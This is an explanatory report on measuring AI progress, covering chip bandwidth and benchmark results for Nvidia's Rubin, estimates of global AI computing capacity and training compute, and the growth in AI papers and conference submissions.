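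Nvidia's recent chips have departed from this trend. From the H100 of 2022 to Rubin, bandwidth rose from 3.35 to 19.2 terabytes a second, or about 55% a year, while dense 16-bit speed rose about 42% a year. The number of 16-bit operations needed per byte fell from about 295 to 208. The number of 8-bit operations needed per byte rose from about 590 to 910, because Nvidia increased 8-bit speed much more. Memory could therefore become less of a bottleneck for 16-bit work and more of one for 8-bit work on the same chip.

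Shorter number formats also help with memory, because the chip has fewer bytes to move. In 4-bit format, the weights in the example would take about a quarter as long to read. Rubin can go further and store a weight as a 3-bit index into a small table of values, which takes 3.125 bits per weight including the table (Ibarra, Shan and Nishball, 2026, *Vera Rubin NVL72 vs GB200 NVL72?*). This saves about a quarter over 4-bit formats and leaves little room for further savings of this kind. The effect on accuracy will depend on how well developers choose the values.

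### Utilization in large training runs

Training suits these chips better because the model processes many tokens at once and uses each weight for all of them. The main losses come from communication among thousands of chips. In 2022, Google reported 46.2% utilization for PaLM, which it trained on 6,144 of its own chips, and estimated 21.3% for OpenAI's GPT-3 of 2020. In 2024, Meta reported 38% to 43% for its largest Llama 3 model, which it trained on up to 16,384 H100s. These figures include only the operations the model requires, not repeated calculations.

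When utilization rose from about 20% to about 40%, developers got twice as much useful work from the same rated speed. From 40%, even perfect software could add only another factor of 2.5. Higher utilization can therefore add to the growth in training compute for a while, but not in the long run.

### MLPerf

The best-known tests of AI hardware are the MLPerf benchmarks, which the industry association MLCommons organizes. MLPerf Training measures how fast a system trains a given model to a target quality, according to MLCommons' *Benchmark Suite Results*. Without that target, a company could get a faster time by using numbers so imprecise that the model learned less. Companies run the tests on their own systems and submit the results for review.

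A shorter training time may only reflect the use of more chips. In the 2025 v5.1 round, Nvidia cut the training time for Llama 3.1 405B, a model with 405 billion weights, by a factor of 2.7. Nvidia's *MLPerf Benchmarks* attributes the gain to twice as many GPUs and to 4-bit training, which allowed higher performance per GPU. If doubling the number of GPUs exactly doubled the speed, each GPU became only 1.35 times as fast.

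The 2026 rounds allow better comparisons between chip generations. In June, Nvidia reported that its GB300 system trained models up to 1.6 times as fast as the GB200 at the same scale. Each system is a rack that combines 72 chips (B300s in the GB300, B200s in the GB200) with ordinary processors. The gain is close to the difference in the chips' rated 4-bit speed, which is 1.5 times as high for the B300 as for the B200, according to Nvidia's own account in IT-Online's *Blackwell Ultra delivers better performance, cost savings* (2026). In November, Nvidia reported that Rubin was up to twice as fast per GPU as the GB300, according to ServerNews' *Платформа NVIDIA Vera Rubin обошла конкурентов во всех тестах MLPerf Training v6.1*.

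That is less than the 2.5-fold gain in Rubin's dense 4-bit rating, but at the top of the range forecast in a January blog post. *Vera Rubin NVL72* (chuanli11, 2026) estimated 1.5 to 2 times the GB300's speed for most work without special tuning. At the time, Nvidia claimed a 3.5-fold gain in training with optimized 4-bit arithmetic.

MLPerf training runs are very short. In June, Nvidia trained Llama 3.1 405B to the benchmark's target in 7.07 minutes on 8,192 GPUs, using 965 GPU-hours. A 90-day run on 10,000 GPUs would use 21.6 million GPU-hours. The benchmark is therefore little help in estimating how much time developers lose to hardware failures and restarts over several months.

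MLPerf also tests inference (running a finished model), but those results are harder to compare between companies. After the April 2026 round, The Decoder's *Nvidia sets new MLPerf records with 288 GPUs* (2026) noted that Nvidia, AMD and Intel had used different models, scenarios and system sizes, and that each had emphasized the results that suited it. MLCommons publishes the companies' own commentaries but does not endorse them, according to its *Supplemental Results Discussion for MLPerf Training v6.0* (2026).

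### Tests of Rubin

Inference tests usually plot interactivity, the number of tokens per second that each user receives, against throughput, the number that the whole system produces per GPU or per megawatt. Serving more users at once raises throughput but lowers interactivity. In one configuration that SemiAnalysis tested, raising interactivity from about 25 to 260 tokens per second cut the throughput of each GPU from about 5,900 to 200. The results for each system therefore form a curve, and the speed ratio between two systems depends on which points on their curves are compared.

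The table lists gains for Rubin per GPU or per unit of power, which range from about 2× to 30×:

| Model | Compared with | Tokens a second per user | Rubin's gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | GB200, 2025 software | about 150 | about 10× per megawatt |
| DeepSeek R1 | GB300, July 2026 software | up to 100 | about 2× per megawatt |
| DeepSeek R1 | GB300, July 2026 software | about 200 | about 4× per megawatt |
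| DeepSeek R1 | GB300, July 2026 software | 300 | 5.4× per megawatt |
| SWE-2 | GB200 | equal for both | up to 4.8× per GPU |
| Kimi K3 | GB300 | at least 50 | over 10× per kilowatt |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | GB300 | 160 | up to 30× per megawatt |

The Rubin data for DeepSeek R1 come from CoreWeave, which rents out Nvidia chips and announced the tenfold gain in July 2026. Ibarra and colleagues, who write for SemiAnalysis, had not verified these data but compared them with their own tests of the older systems. CoreWeave had compared Rubin with a year-old result for the GB200. Compared with a GB300 running current software, Rubin is between two and about four times as fast over most of the range.

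The 5.4× gain at 300 tokens a second, by contrast, arises because the GB300 is near its limit, not because Rubin pulls further ahead. The GB300 can serve very few users at that speed, so the ratio has a tiny denominator. At 350 tokens a second, it can't serve the model at all, and the ratio is undefined. A seller who can choose the comparison point can therefore get almost any ratio by picking a speed close enough to the older chip's limit.

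Nvidia's result for Kimi K3, on the new MLPerf Endpoints benchmark, shows the same effect in detail. The comparison requires at least 50 tokens a second per user, including the wait for the first token. Nvidia lists these two configurations:

| | Rubin | GB300 |
|---|---|---|
| GPUs | 32 | 48 |
| Requests at once | 1,024 | 48 |
| Tokens a second in total | 41,414 | 2,210 |
| Operating power | 100.9 kW | 60 kW |
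| Tokens a second per user | 50.4 | 56.2 |
| First token within (90% of requests) | 4.7 s | 2.3 s |

Rubin produced 410 tokens a second per kilowatt and the GB300 produced 37, a ratio of 11. Per GPU, the same two runs give a ratio of 28. No single component of Rubin is close to 28 times as good. Its 4-bit speed is 2.5 times the B300's, and its bandwidth is about 2.4 times. Most of the difference is because each Rubin chip handled 32 requests at once and each GB300 chip handled only one. A lower speed requirement would probably have let the GB300 handle more requests at once and narrowed the gap. Rubin's users could also wait twice as long for the first token. By November, MLCommons had verified the GB300's results but not Rubin's.

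Nvidia measured the thirtyfold gain itself and announced it in August in *Up to 30x More Work Per Watt* (Koparkar, 2026). The test used AgentX, a SemiAnalysis benchmark that replays recorded sessions of an AI coding agent, including the pauses while the agent runs other programs. Every system gets the same requests, and the test is fairly realistic for a common kind of work. But the ratio applies at 160 tokens a second per user, and SemiAnalysis had not yet reviewed the result when Nvidia published it.

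Nvidia's earlier claims vary just as much. It says that on AgentX, the GB300 is up to 15 times as efficient as the older H200 for DeepSeek V4-Pro and up to 80 times as efficient for the larger Kimi K3. The 15-fold gain can't be multiplied by Rubin's 30-fold gain over the GB300 to compare Rubin with the H200, because the two maxima may occur at different speeds per user. The product would be 450, though Rubin's memory bandwidth is only four times the H200's.

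SemiAnalysis's own AgentX results for Rubin contain a similar contrast. In September, Asianet Newsable reported that SemiAnalysis had found Rubin delivered up to 67 times the throughput per dollar of a GB300 at 170 tokens a second. In the same analysis, Rubin would earn about 39% more revenue and 42% more profit per gigawatt than the best GB300 configuration. The smaller figures probably matter more to a company that can choose how to run each system, because it would not run a GB300 at the speeds where it performs worst.

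Cognition, an Nvidia customer that makes the coding agent Devin, measured throughput per GPU on Rubin at up to 4.8 times that of a GB200 with its SWE-2 model, and 3.8 times in reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from the results of its own attempts. Mynavi News, which reported the results, cautions that this does not mean Rubin is 4.8 times as fast in general (*NVIDIA次世代GPU「Rubin」動作開始。AIエージェントでBlackwell GB200比最大4.8倍のスループット*, 2026).

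### From test results to a growth rate

The two MLPerf training gains, 1.6× from the GB200 to the GB300 and 2× from the GB300 to Rubin, combine to 3.2× over about two years, or 79% a year. Both are Nvidia's best cases and may come from different models, so the typical gain was probably smaller. Still, they are evidence that chips have improved quickly at training.

For inference, the growth rate depends on how fast each user wants the text. Ibarra and colleagues estimate that Rubin costs its owner $3.57 per GPU-hour, against $1.84 for a GB200. At speeds up to 100 tokens a second per user, Rubin produces about 1.5 times as many tokens per dollar as a GB200 with current software, a gain of 22% a year over two years. At 200 to 250 tokens a second, it produces three times as many, a gain of 73% a year. Del Sozzo and colleagues' growth rate for rated speed per dollar, 41% a year, lies between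 these two.

Rubin will probably look better in later tests because its software is still new. CoreWeave's optimizations raised the GB200's throughput per megawatt more than fourfold in three months, according to SiliconANGLE's *Nvidia doubles down on AI factories* (2026). Such gains make it hard to date progress because they come after the chip's release and may also apply to chips that companies already own. Software can also limit hardware performance. On the model MiniMax M3, SemiAnalysis found that ordinary B200 and B300 servers outperformed the racks with 72 connected chips, because the program that distributes requests could not keep up.

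None of these tests provides a long series of results. MLPerf Training added two models in June 2026 (MLCommons, 2026), and SemiAnalysis has stopped developing its older fixed-length test in favour of AgentX. These changes keep the tests close to the work buyers need done, but they leave a 2026 result with no comparable result from 2018. The tests can measure how much of a rated gain reaches users from one chip generation to the next, but not how fast chips have improved over a decade or more.

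## Estimates of the total computing power used for AI

Chip ratings and tests describe a single chip or rack of chips, and nobody publishes a complete count of the chips in use, so outside analysts estimate total computing power from sales, company statements, electricity use and satellite images.

### Estimating the stock of chips

The most complete estimates start from sales. Nvidia reports its revenue from AI chips and servers every quarter. Epoch AI splits that revenue among chip models, mostly using Nvidia's comments to investors, and divides each model's share by an estimated price to get the number of chips. If one model brought in $30 billion in a quarter, Nvidia sold a million chips at $30,000 each, but only 750,000 at $40,000. Most of the 90% intervals in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* span a factor of about two. The Nvidia figures are the most reliable. The figures for Amazon's Trainium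 chips are the least reliable, because Amazon's large data centers can be used to establish only a minimum number and few analysts follow the chip.

Epoch AI adds up different chips by converting them to H100-equivalents based on their dense 8-bit ratings. Google's TPU v7 is about 2.3 times as fast as an H100 in that format, so each one counts as about 2.3 H100s. The choice of format makes little difference for most chips, but Nvidia's Rubin has an unusually high 8-bit rating and counts as nearly nine H100s at 8 bits, compared with only four at 16 bits. Once Nvidia sells Rubin in large numbers, the world total will depend much more on the format.

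Other estimates start from electric power. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), OpenAI is the only leading developer that has directly disclosed its power capacity over time. It had about 0.2 gigawatts (GW) at the end of 2023, 0.6 GW a year later and 1.9 GW at the end of 2025. To convert power into chips, Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* assumes that the mix of chips OpenAI adds each year resembles Nvidia's sales that year, and accounts for the power each kind of chip uses in a typical server. This gives an estimate of 1.74 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, with a 90% interval of 1.25 to 2.19 million.

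The estimate depends heavily on the assumed mix of chips. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) estimates a site's power by multiplying the rated power of its chips by 2.03 to account for other computer hardware, then by a factor for cooling and electrical losses (1.10 for 2025). By this formula, a 700-watt H100 needs about 1,560 watts, so 1.9 GW would run only 1.2 million of them. Epoch AI's figure is higher because by then most of OpenAI's computing power came from Blackwell chips, which do more computation per watt.

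The allowance for other equipment is uncertain. The *AI Index Report 2026*, a yearly survey from Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI, gives the world's AI chips a combined power rating of 11.8 GW at the end of 2025. It multiplies this by about 2.5 to get 29.6 GW for the data centers. Pilz and colleagues' factors would give 26 GW, and Epoch AI's rule of thumb, a factor of two, would give 24 GW.

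Analysts can check individual sites with satellite images, which show buildings, substations and cooling equipment. The size of the cooling equipment suggests how much heat a site has to remove, and so how much power it uses. The images don't show which chips are inside or how heavily they are used. By September 2026, the explorer described in Epoch AI's *AI data centers* covered 86 sites with an estimated 44% of the world's AI computing power.

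### Installed capacity

Stanford HAI, using Epoch AI's data, estimates that the world's AI computing capacity grew by a factor of 3.3 a year from 2022, reaching 17.1 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. The data for the last quarter are probably incomplete, because they show an increase of only about half a million H100-equivalents, compared with 3.9 million the quarter before. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (May 2026) puts the total sold by the end of 2025 at roughly 20 million.

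Not all of those chips were running. The working total was about 16 million if a chip takes one quarter to install, and about 12 million if it takes two. Epoch AI doesn't subtract chips that owners have retired, though this probably matters little because most of the stock is recent. Stanford HAI notes that the data for some makers begin only in 2024, so the early totals leave out their chips and growth looks somewhat faster than it was.

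Growth has also slowed from its peak. According to Epoch AI, the computing power that companies bought each quarter grew about sixfold in 2023, after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4, and has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024. Signs of further slowing are not statistically significant and may only reflect a lull before Nvidia's Rubin chips, which had not yet contributed to the company's reported sales in the quarter that ended in July 2026. In November 2026, Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported that total capacity had grown 2.6 times in a year. This is a better guide to the current pace than 3.3, which includes the surge of 2023.

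### More chips and faster chips

Pilz and colleagues measured how much of the growth comes from better chips. They collected public information on about 500 AI supercomputers that began operating between 2019 and early 2025. They included only systems located on one campus and at least 1% as fast as the fastest system at the time. To find them, they ran automated web searches, used a language model to pick out possible systems, and checked the entries by hand. They fitted growth rates to the 57 systems that ranked among the world's ten fastest when they began operating.

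The speed of these leading systems grew 2.5 times a year in 16-bit arithmetic (90% interval 2.4 to 2.7). The number of chips per system grew 1.6 times a year (1.5 to 1.8), and so did the speed of each chip (1.5 to 1.7). The two factors multiply, so the way to divide the credit is to take logarithms, which add:

ln 2.5 ≈ ln 1.6 + ln 1.6, or 0.92 ≈ 0.47 + 0.47.

Each factor therefore accounts for about half of the growth. Across its interval, the number of chips would account for 44% to 64%.

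Summit, the fastest AI supercomputer in 2019, had 27,648 Nvidia V100s, and xAI's Colossus had 200,000 H100s and H200s in March 2025. Colossus had 7.2 times as many chips, and each was 7.9 times as fast, so it was 57 times as fast as Summit overall. That is growth of 1.9 times a year. The fitted rate is higher because Summit started up in 2018, before the period of the fit, and was far above the later trend. Pilz and colleagues found several such systems from 2017 and 2018, but they can't tell whether these really were the largest of their time or whether their dataset is missing others.

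The data cover only an estimated 10–20% of existing capacity, and coverage is uneven: 43% for Meta, 10% for Amazon's cloud business and none for Apple. If the data miss even one very large system, the results could shift, although the 2.5-fold growth rate is close to what Epoch AI later found for chip sales.

Faster chips cost more, so the even split between more chips and faster chips also overstates the contribution of hardware progress. The speed of the leading systems grew 2.5 times a year while their hardware costs grew 1.9 times a year after inflation, so each dollar bought about 1.3 times as much speed as the year before. On the same logarithmic scale, about 70% of the growth in speed came from higher spending and 30% from more speed per dollar. The cost data are rough, and Pilz and colleagues expect 90% of their estimates to be within a factor of three of the true cost.

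### Training compute

Analysts estimate the compute used to train a model in two main ways. If they know the hardware, they multiply the number of chips by their rated speed, utilization and training time. If they know the model's size and the amount of training data, they can count the operations. Each token requires about two operations per weight to make a prediction and about four more to work out how to adjust the weights. GPT-3 had 175 billion weights and trained on about 300 billion tokens, so its training took 6 × 175 × 10^9 × 300 × 10^9, or about 3 × 10^23 FLOP. According to Epoch AI, that training run took two weeks in 2020 and would take less than two hours on Colossus.

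The hardware method multiplies several estimates together, so their errors compound. If analysts know the number of chips, the length of the run and the utilization each to within a factor of 1.5, and the errors are independent, the total is uncertain by a factor of about two. The actual uncertainty may be larger because developers now disclose so little. Stanford HAI reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer publish the number of weights, the amount of data or the length of training for several of their largest models.

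When both methods fail, Epoch AI sometimes infers a model's compute from its benchmark scores, by comparing them with the scores of models whose compute it knows. These estimates help fill in a chart of compute over time, but they are not evidence that more compute makes models better, because they are based on that assumption.

Long-run growth rates are much more reliable than single estimates. If compute grew fivefold a year for six years, an error of a factor of two in the last value would change the estimated annual growth only to about 4.5-fold or 5.6-fold. Over a single year, the same error would change it to 2.5-fold or 10-fold.

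Epoch AI estimates that the training compute of leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020 (90% interval 4 to 6). Pilz and colleagues use an earlier estimate of 4.2-fold annual growth for the largest models of any kind from 2018 to 2024. The largest training run Epoch AI lists is for xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. This is about 1,600 times the compute used to train GPT-3, which works out to a little over fourfold growth a year between the two releases. Data on closed models since early 2025 are sparse.

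Chip speed alone can't account for growth this fast. The table shows the growth rates that Pilz and colleagues report or use.

| Quantity | Growth a year |
|---|---|
| Training compute of the largest models | 4.2× |
| Speed of the leading company-owned supercomputers, in their fastest format | 3.0× |
| Length of the largest training runs | 1.4× |
| Speed per chip, 16-bit, leading systems | 1.6× |
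| Chips per leading system | 1.6× |

Supercomputer speed grew by a factor of 3.0 and run length by a factor of 1.4, which together account for all of the 4.2-fold growth. Speed per chip grew by a factor of 1.6, which accounts for about a third of the total growth on a logarithmic scale. Most of the rest comes from buying more chips and running them for longer, and a smaller part comes from the move to shorter number formats.

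Longer training runs can't add much more compute. Pilz and colleagues calculate that if the trend continued, the largest runs in 2030 might last 16 months, which is longer than an earlier study considered worthwhile. By the end of such a run, the developer would be using chips and methods more than a year old. If runs stop getting longer, the computing power of supercomputers will have to grow by a factor of four to five each year, instead of about three, to keep training compute on its trend.

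### How developers divide their computing power

A model's final training run uses a small part of a large developer's chips. At 40% utilization, OpenAI's 1.7 million H100-equivalents would finish a run the size of Grok 4's in about nine days. Pilz and colleagues found that from 2019 to 2025, the largest company-owned supercomputers were consistently about ten times as fast as the largest training runs required.

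Much of the remaining capacity goes to serving users. Epoch AI estimates that about half of OpenAI's compute in 2025 went to research and training and half to inference. The estimated share for research and training was larger in 2024, when most of that compute went to experiments rather than final training runs.

A developer can therefore train a new flagship model with less compute than the previous one, even as its total compute grows. Epoch AI argued in September 2025 that OpenAI had probably used less training compute for GPT-5 (August 2025) than for GPT-4.5 (February 2025). OpenAI has published neither figure. GPT-4.5 came from an unusually large pre-training run, the phase in which a model learns from large amounts of text. For GPT-5, OpenAI seems to have started from a smaller model and relied more on post-training, which refines a model through reinforcement learning and other methods.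 Post-training then offered larger gains per dollar, but OpenAI probably had too little time to scale it up enough to make up the difference in compute. Epoch AI expected training compute to rise again with GPT-6.

OpenAI's total computing power roughly quadrupled during that same year, while the training compute of its flagship models declined. The argument for transformative AI usually relies on training compute, but estimates for single training runs leave out the compute used for experiments, which also help developers improve their models.

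### Who gains from cheaper computing

*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) distinguishes two effects of cheaper compute and more efficient use of it. More developers can afford to train a model of a given capability (the access effect), and every developer can reach a higher capability with the same budget (the performance effect). Because the performance effect also benefits the leaders, they can stay ahead while others reach the capabilities the leaders had earlier.

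At a 30% gain in value a year, a training run that costs $100 million today would cost about $27 million in five years. A developer that still had $100 million could buy 3.7 times as much compute. If a leader's budget also grew 1.9 times a year, as hardware spending on the leading supercomputers did, it could buy about 90 times as much. (Algorithmic progress would make the run cheaper still, and would again help both groups.)

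Ownership of AI computing power has also become more concentrated. Governments and universities owned the largest AI supercomputers in 2019, but their leading systems grew 1.9 times a year, while those of companies grew 2.7 times. By March 2025, the fastest known public system, El Capitan, had 22% of the speed of xAI's Colossus. Five companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. Smaller developers can rent these companies' chips, which reduces the effect of concentrated ownership, but most academic budgets can't cover large rentals.

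### Manufacturing and memory

TSMC in Taiwan makes almost every leading AI chip. Pilz and colleagues cite a forecast that chip production can grow by a factor of 1.3 to 2 a year until 2030. Combined with their figure of 1.6-fold yearly growth in speed per chip, that would allow new computing power to grow by a factor of 2.1 to 3.2 a year. The current growth factor of about 2.5 is within this range, but training compute is growing faster than the range allows, by a factor of four to five a year.

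One supplier's output can grow very quickly for a short time. Epoch AI estimates that Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPUs, shipped about 800,000 of them in the third quarter of 2026, about 65% more than in the second. The combined computing power of the chips shipped doubled to 2 million H100-equivalents, because the newer chips were also faster.

Memory accounts for a growing share of the cost of AI chips. By May 2026, it made up nearly two-thirds of component costs, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. At that share, a 30% rise in memory prices would add about 20% to component costs. Three companies (SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron) lead the market for high-bandwidth memory. The overall shortage of computing power already affects customers. Epoch AI reported in May that hourly GPU rental prices had risen about 30% in 2026.

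### Electric power

Pilz and colleagues expected electric power to become the main limit. They calculated that if their trends continued, the leading system in June 2030 would have two million chips, cost $200 billion in hardware and need 9 GW, as much as nine nuclear reactors can generate. In early 2025, when they made this projection, no one had publicly reported a data center campus above 1 GW.

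The largest sites have so far grown faster than this forecast, which gave 500,000 H100-equivalents and 600 megawatts for June 2026. Epoch AI has since estimated the campus that Amazon built for Anthropic at New Carlisle, Indiana, at roughly 700,000 H100-equivalents and 1,100 megawatts. The record for computing power at one site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, according to Epoch AI, and the record for electric power every ten months since mid-2024.

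Powering a single site may be easier than meeting total electricity demand, because developers can spread a training run over several sites. Google reportedly did this for Gemini 1.0 and OpenAI for GPT-4.5, but it does not reduce the total. If the world's AI computing power kept growing 2.5 times a year and energy efficiency improved 1.34 times a year, as it did for the leading supercomputers, power needs would grow nearly 1.9 times a year. The needs of AI data centers would then rise from Stanford HAI's figure of 29.6 GW to almost 700 GW by the end of 2030, more than twenty times the peak demand of New York state.

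### Spending

Money may be the first limit on the growth of computing power. Epoch AI expected spending on AI chips and data centers to approach $1 trillion a year in 2026, or almost 1% of the world's output. This spending already took up most of the operating profits of the large cloud companies, whose capital spending was growing about 70% a year. If computing power per dollar rises 30% a year, 70% more spending buys 2.2 times as much new computing power as the year before, close to the measured 2.5 times.

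The leading developers have grown faster than this by taking a larger share of the total. Epoch AI's median estimates for OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta's AI lab and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) at the end of 2025 add up to 6.1 million H100-equivalents, which is 38% of the world's working capacity if the world had 16 million. OpenAI and Anthropic together had 15–20%. In Epoch AI's example, two developers together start with 20% and quadruple their computing power every year while the world's total triples. Their share doubles in two and a half years and reaches roughly 80% in five.

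After that, their growth could not exceed the world's. To sustain fourfold annual growth, the whole industry would have to quadruple the computing power it buys each year, roughly tripling its spending if chips give 30% better value. Starting from $1 trillion in 2027, spending would pass $9 trillion in 2029. Epoch AI considers such growth feasible only if AI itself dramatically speeds up the economy. Otherwise, it expects the growth of computing power to slow within a few years, though even constant spending would keep adding to the stock and chips would continue to improve.

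## Counts of AI papers and conference submissions

Papers are easier to count than chips because researchers publish most of them openly. Still, some totals differ by a factor of two, and the growth rates differ by much more, because people counting papers make different choices about which ones are about AI and whether to count a paper once or every time it appears.

### What each count includes

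The simplest counts use arXiv's subject categories. An author picks a primary category for each preprint and can also list it under others. Anyone who adds up the category totals without removing duplicates will count some papers two or three times. The overlap is probably large in AI, since a paper on training image classifiers could fit under artificial intelligence, machine learning and computer vision.

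Other counts use software to find AI papers. Stanford HAI takes its data from OpenAlex, an open catalogue of scholarly work, and runs the CSO Classifier on each paper's title and abstract. The classifier searches these for 15,000 computer science topics, by exact match and by similarity of meaning, then drops outliers and adds broader topics. The count covers only English-language publications in computer science, so it probably misses many papers that apply AI in medicine or physics.

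The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research group at Georgetown University, uses models it trained on the subject tags of arXiv papers to flag AI papers in a much larger collection. Its definition of which publications to count has changed. Our World in Data's *Scholarly publications in artificial intelligence* (2025), which republishes the CSET data, describes a count of English- and Chinese-language work that includes books and theses. About six months later, Our World in Data's *Annual scholarly publications on artificial intelligence* (2026) describes a count of articles, conference papers, working papers and preprints with English titles or abstracts. Totals from the two editions are therefore not comparable.

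CSET also counts a paper once for every country where its authors work, and Our World in Data calculates the world total from the country figures. If the total is a simple sum, a paper with authors in the United States and Japan counts twice, and more international collaboration would raise the total even if the number of papers stayed the same.

Stanford HAI's counts of AI publications changed when it switched to OpenAlex in 2025. *Position: Embracing Negative Results in Machine Learning* (Karl, Kemeter and colleagues, 2024) cites an earlier edition of HAI's AI Index that put the total at almost 500,000 in 2021. The 2026 edition gives 258,000 for 2024. AI research did not shrink by half in three years, so joining the two editions into one series would show a false decline.

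### Growth rates

In Stanford HAI's current count, AI publications rose from about 102,000 in 2013 to 258,000 in 2024, an average of 8.8% a year. Growth in 2024 was 6.3%, which suggests a modest slowdown, but the 2024 total may still rise as databases add papers they missed.

arXiv has grown faster. The 23-month doubling time that Krenn and colleagues give in *Predicting the Future of AI with AI* amounts to 44% a year, and Karl and colleagues report that the number of papers passed 4,000 a month in 2023. More recently, the economist Goldsmith-Pinkham, in *The number of economics papers is not exploding on arXiv*, found that new papers in arXiv's machine-learning category grew 18% a year from 2022 to 2024 and 18% again from 2024 to 2026. The two growth rates are not strictly comparable, because Krenn and colleagues combined several categories and covered a much longer period. Still, growth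 on arXiv has probably slowed since the early 2020s. Starting from 4,000 papers a month, three years at 44% would give nearly 12,000, and three years at 18% about 6,600.

NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences, received 9,467 submissions in 2020 and 21,575 in 2025 (NeurIPS, *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs*, 2025). ICLR, another large machine-learning conference, received 11,603 in 2025 and 19,525 in 2026 (ICLR, *ICLR2026 Fact Sheet*, 2026). CVPR, the main computer vision conference, received 16,092 in 2026, 24% more than in 2025 (Computer Vision Foundation, *CVPR 2026 Fields 16,000+ Paper Submissions on Technical Advances in AI*, 2026).

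| Series | Latest total | Growth a year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI papers on arXiv (Krenn and colleagues) | over 4,000 a month (2023) | 44% | 1.9 years |
| Machine-learning papers on arXiv | – | 18% (2022–2026) | 4.2 years |
| AI publications in computer science (Stanford HAI) | 258,000 (2024) | 8.8% (2013–2024) | 8.2 years |
| NeurIPS submissions | 21,575 (2025) | 18% (2020–2025) | 4.2 years |
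| CVPR submissions | 16,092 (2026) | 24% (2025–2026) | 3.2 years |
| ICLR submissions | 19,525 (2026) | 68% (2025–2026) | 1.3 years |

Over ten years, growth of 44% a year multiplies the number of papers by 37, growth of 18% by about 5, and growth of 8.8% by 2.3. All three are exponential, so readers can learn very little about how fast AI research is growing from the common statement that its growth is exponential.

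Growth has slowed or held steady in the broad counts, but it has sped up at ICLR and probably at CVPR. CVPR's organizers say submissions more than doubled in five years. Doubling in that time takes growth of only about 15% a year, well below the latest 24%.

The big conferences are a small part of the whole. NeurIPS 2025, ICLR 2026 and CVPR 2026 together accepted about 14,700 papers, equal to less than 6% of Stanford HAI's total for 2024. In Stanford HAI's data, the share of AI publications that appeared at conferences of any kind fell from 36.6% in 2013 to 23.8% in 2024. That implies growth of less than 5% a year in conference papers, so the rush to publish at conferences seems to be concentrated at a few prestigious ones. (Some recent preprints will move into the conference column once the database records where they appeared.)

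### Official and unofficial conference totals

Many reports of ICLR's growth use unofficial numbers. *ICLR 2026 Submission Storm*, a CSPaper forum post by the user root (2025), gives 11,672 submissions for 2025 and 19,797 for 2026, an increase of 70%. Paper Copilot's *iclr 2026 statistics* (2026) lists 19,814 for 2026. The small difference from the official total probably comes from how each source treats withdrawn and early-rejected papers. Paper Copilot's *iclr statistics* states that its totals include both.

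The forum post also gives 4,955 submissions for 2023 and 7,304 for 2024. If those figures are right, ICLR's submissions grew 47%, then 60%, then 70%, and quadrupled in three years.

A conference's acceptance rate can depend heavily on whether withdrawn papers are counted. ICLR's *A Retrospective on the ICLR 2026 Review Process* (2026) reports 5,042 withdrawn papers and 779 that the organizers rejected without full review for breaking rules. Of the 13,763 papers that received a decision, ICLR accepted 5,355, or 39%. The official acceptance rate is lower, at 27.4%, because it divides the accepted papers by all valid submissions.

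Although reviewers have approved accepted papers, counting them may not measure research better than counting submissions, because some conferences accept a fairly steady share of what they receive. NeurIPS describes its 24.5% acceptance rate for 2025 as on par with earlier years, and CVPR's rate has stayed in the low to mid 20s. If a conference accepts about a quarter of its submissions, its accepted papers will double when submissions double, whether or not the number of good papers has doubled. NeurIPS says that venue space played a negligible role in its decisions and that it accepted fewer papers than it had room for. ICLR became more selective in 2026, when its acceptance rate fell from 32% to 27%, but it still accepted 45% more papers than the year before.

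For NeurIPS 2026, the available official figures cover only smaller parts of the conference. *Announcing the NeurIPS 2026 Workshops* (2026) reports 477 workshop proposals, which it calls a significant increase. In its June newsletter, NeurIPS said it would reject 178 papers, or 18.4% of submissions to its position paper track, under its policy on machine-written text. That implies about 970 submissions to the track. The main-track total for 2025 excludes position papers and papers in the separate datasets and benchmarks track.

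Politics may distort the NeurIPS total for 2026. In March, the conference's handbook excluded institutions under US sanctions, and the China Computer Federation called on Chinese researchers not to submit papers. The Chinese state-run newspaper Global Times reported in *Top AI conference NeurIPS issues apology for following US sanctions policy* that NeurIPS had apologized and changed the text. However, the China Association for Science and Technology said it would not recognize NeurIPS 2026 papers as representative work in its evaluations. Since China produces more AI publications than any other country, a low total for 2026 would not necessarily mean that research had slowed.

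ICLR's total for 2027 will also be hard to compare with earlier totals, because the conference has introduced limits on submissions. ICLR's *Submission policies for ICLR 2027* allows each author at most 20 papers, and at most one on which no author qualifies as a reviewer. Under ICLR's rules for authors, the organizers will randomly reject papers above these limits. The 20-paper limit should have little effect on the total, since fewer than 0.2% of authors exceeded it in 2026. The limit on papers with no qualified reviewer among their authors matters more, because such papers made up about a fifth of the 2026 submissions.

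### Resubmitted papers

Conference totals count a rejected paper again each time its authors submit it elsewhere. Suppose several conferences follow one another, and each receives 20,000 submissions and rejects 75% of them. If authors send half of the rejected papers to the next conference, 7,500 of its submissions (20,000 × 0.75 × 0.5) are resubmissions and 12,500 are new.

| Conferences | Submissions | Distinct papers |
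|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20,000 | 20,000 |
| 2 | 40,000 | 32,500 |
| 3 | 60,000 | 45,000 |
| 4 | 80,000 | 57,500 |

Over a long series of conferences, the number of distinct papers approaches 62.5% of the number of submissions, so authors submit each paper an average of 1.6 times. Although each conference accepts only 25% of its submissions, 40% of the papers are eventually accepted.

A constant resubmission rate inflates every year's total by the same factor and does not affect the growth rate, but a change in the resubmission rate does. Suppose authors write 12,500 new papers for each conference and 75% of submissions are rejected. If authors began resubmitting 80% of rejected papers instead of half, submissions to each conference would rise from 20,000 to 12,500 / (1 − 0.75 × 0.8) = 31,250, an increase of 56% without any increase in new papers.

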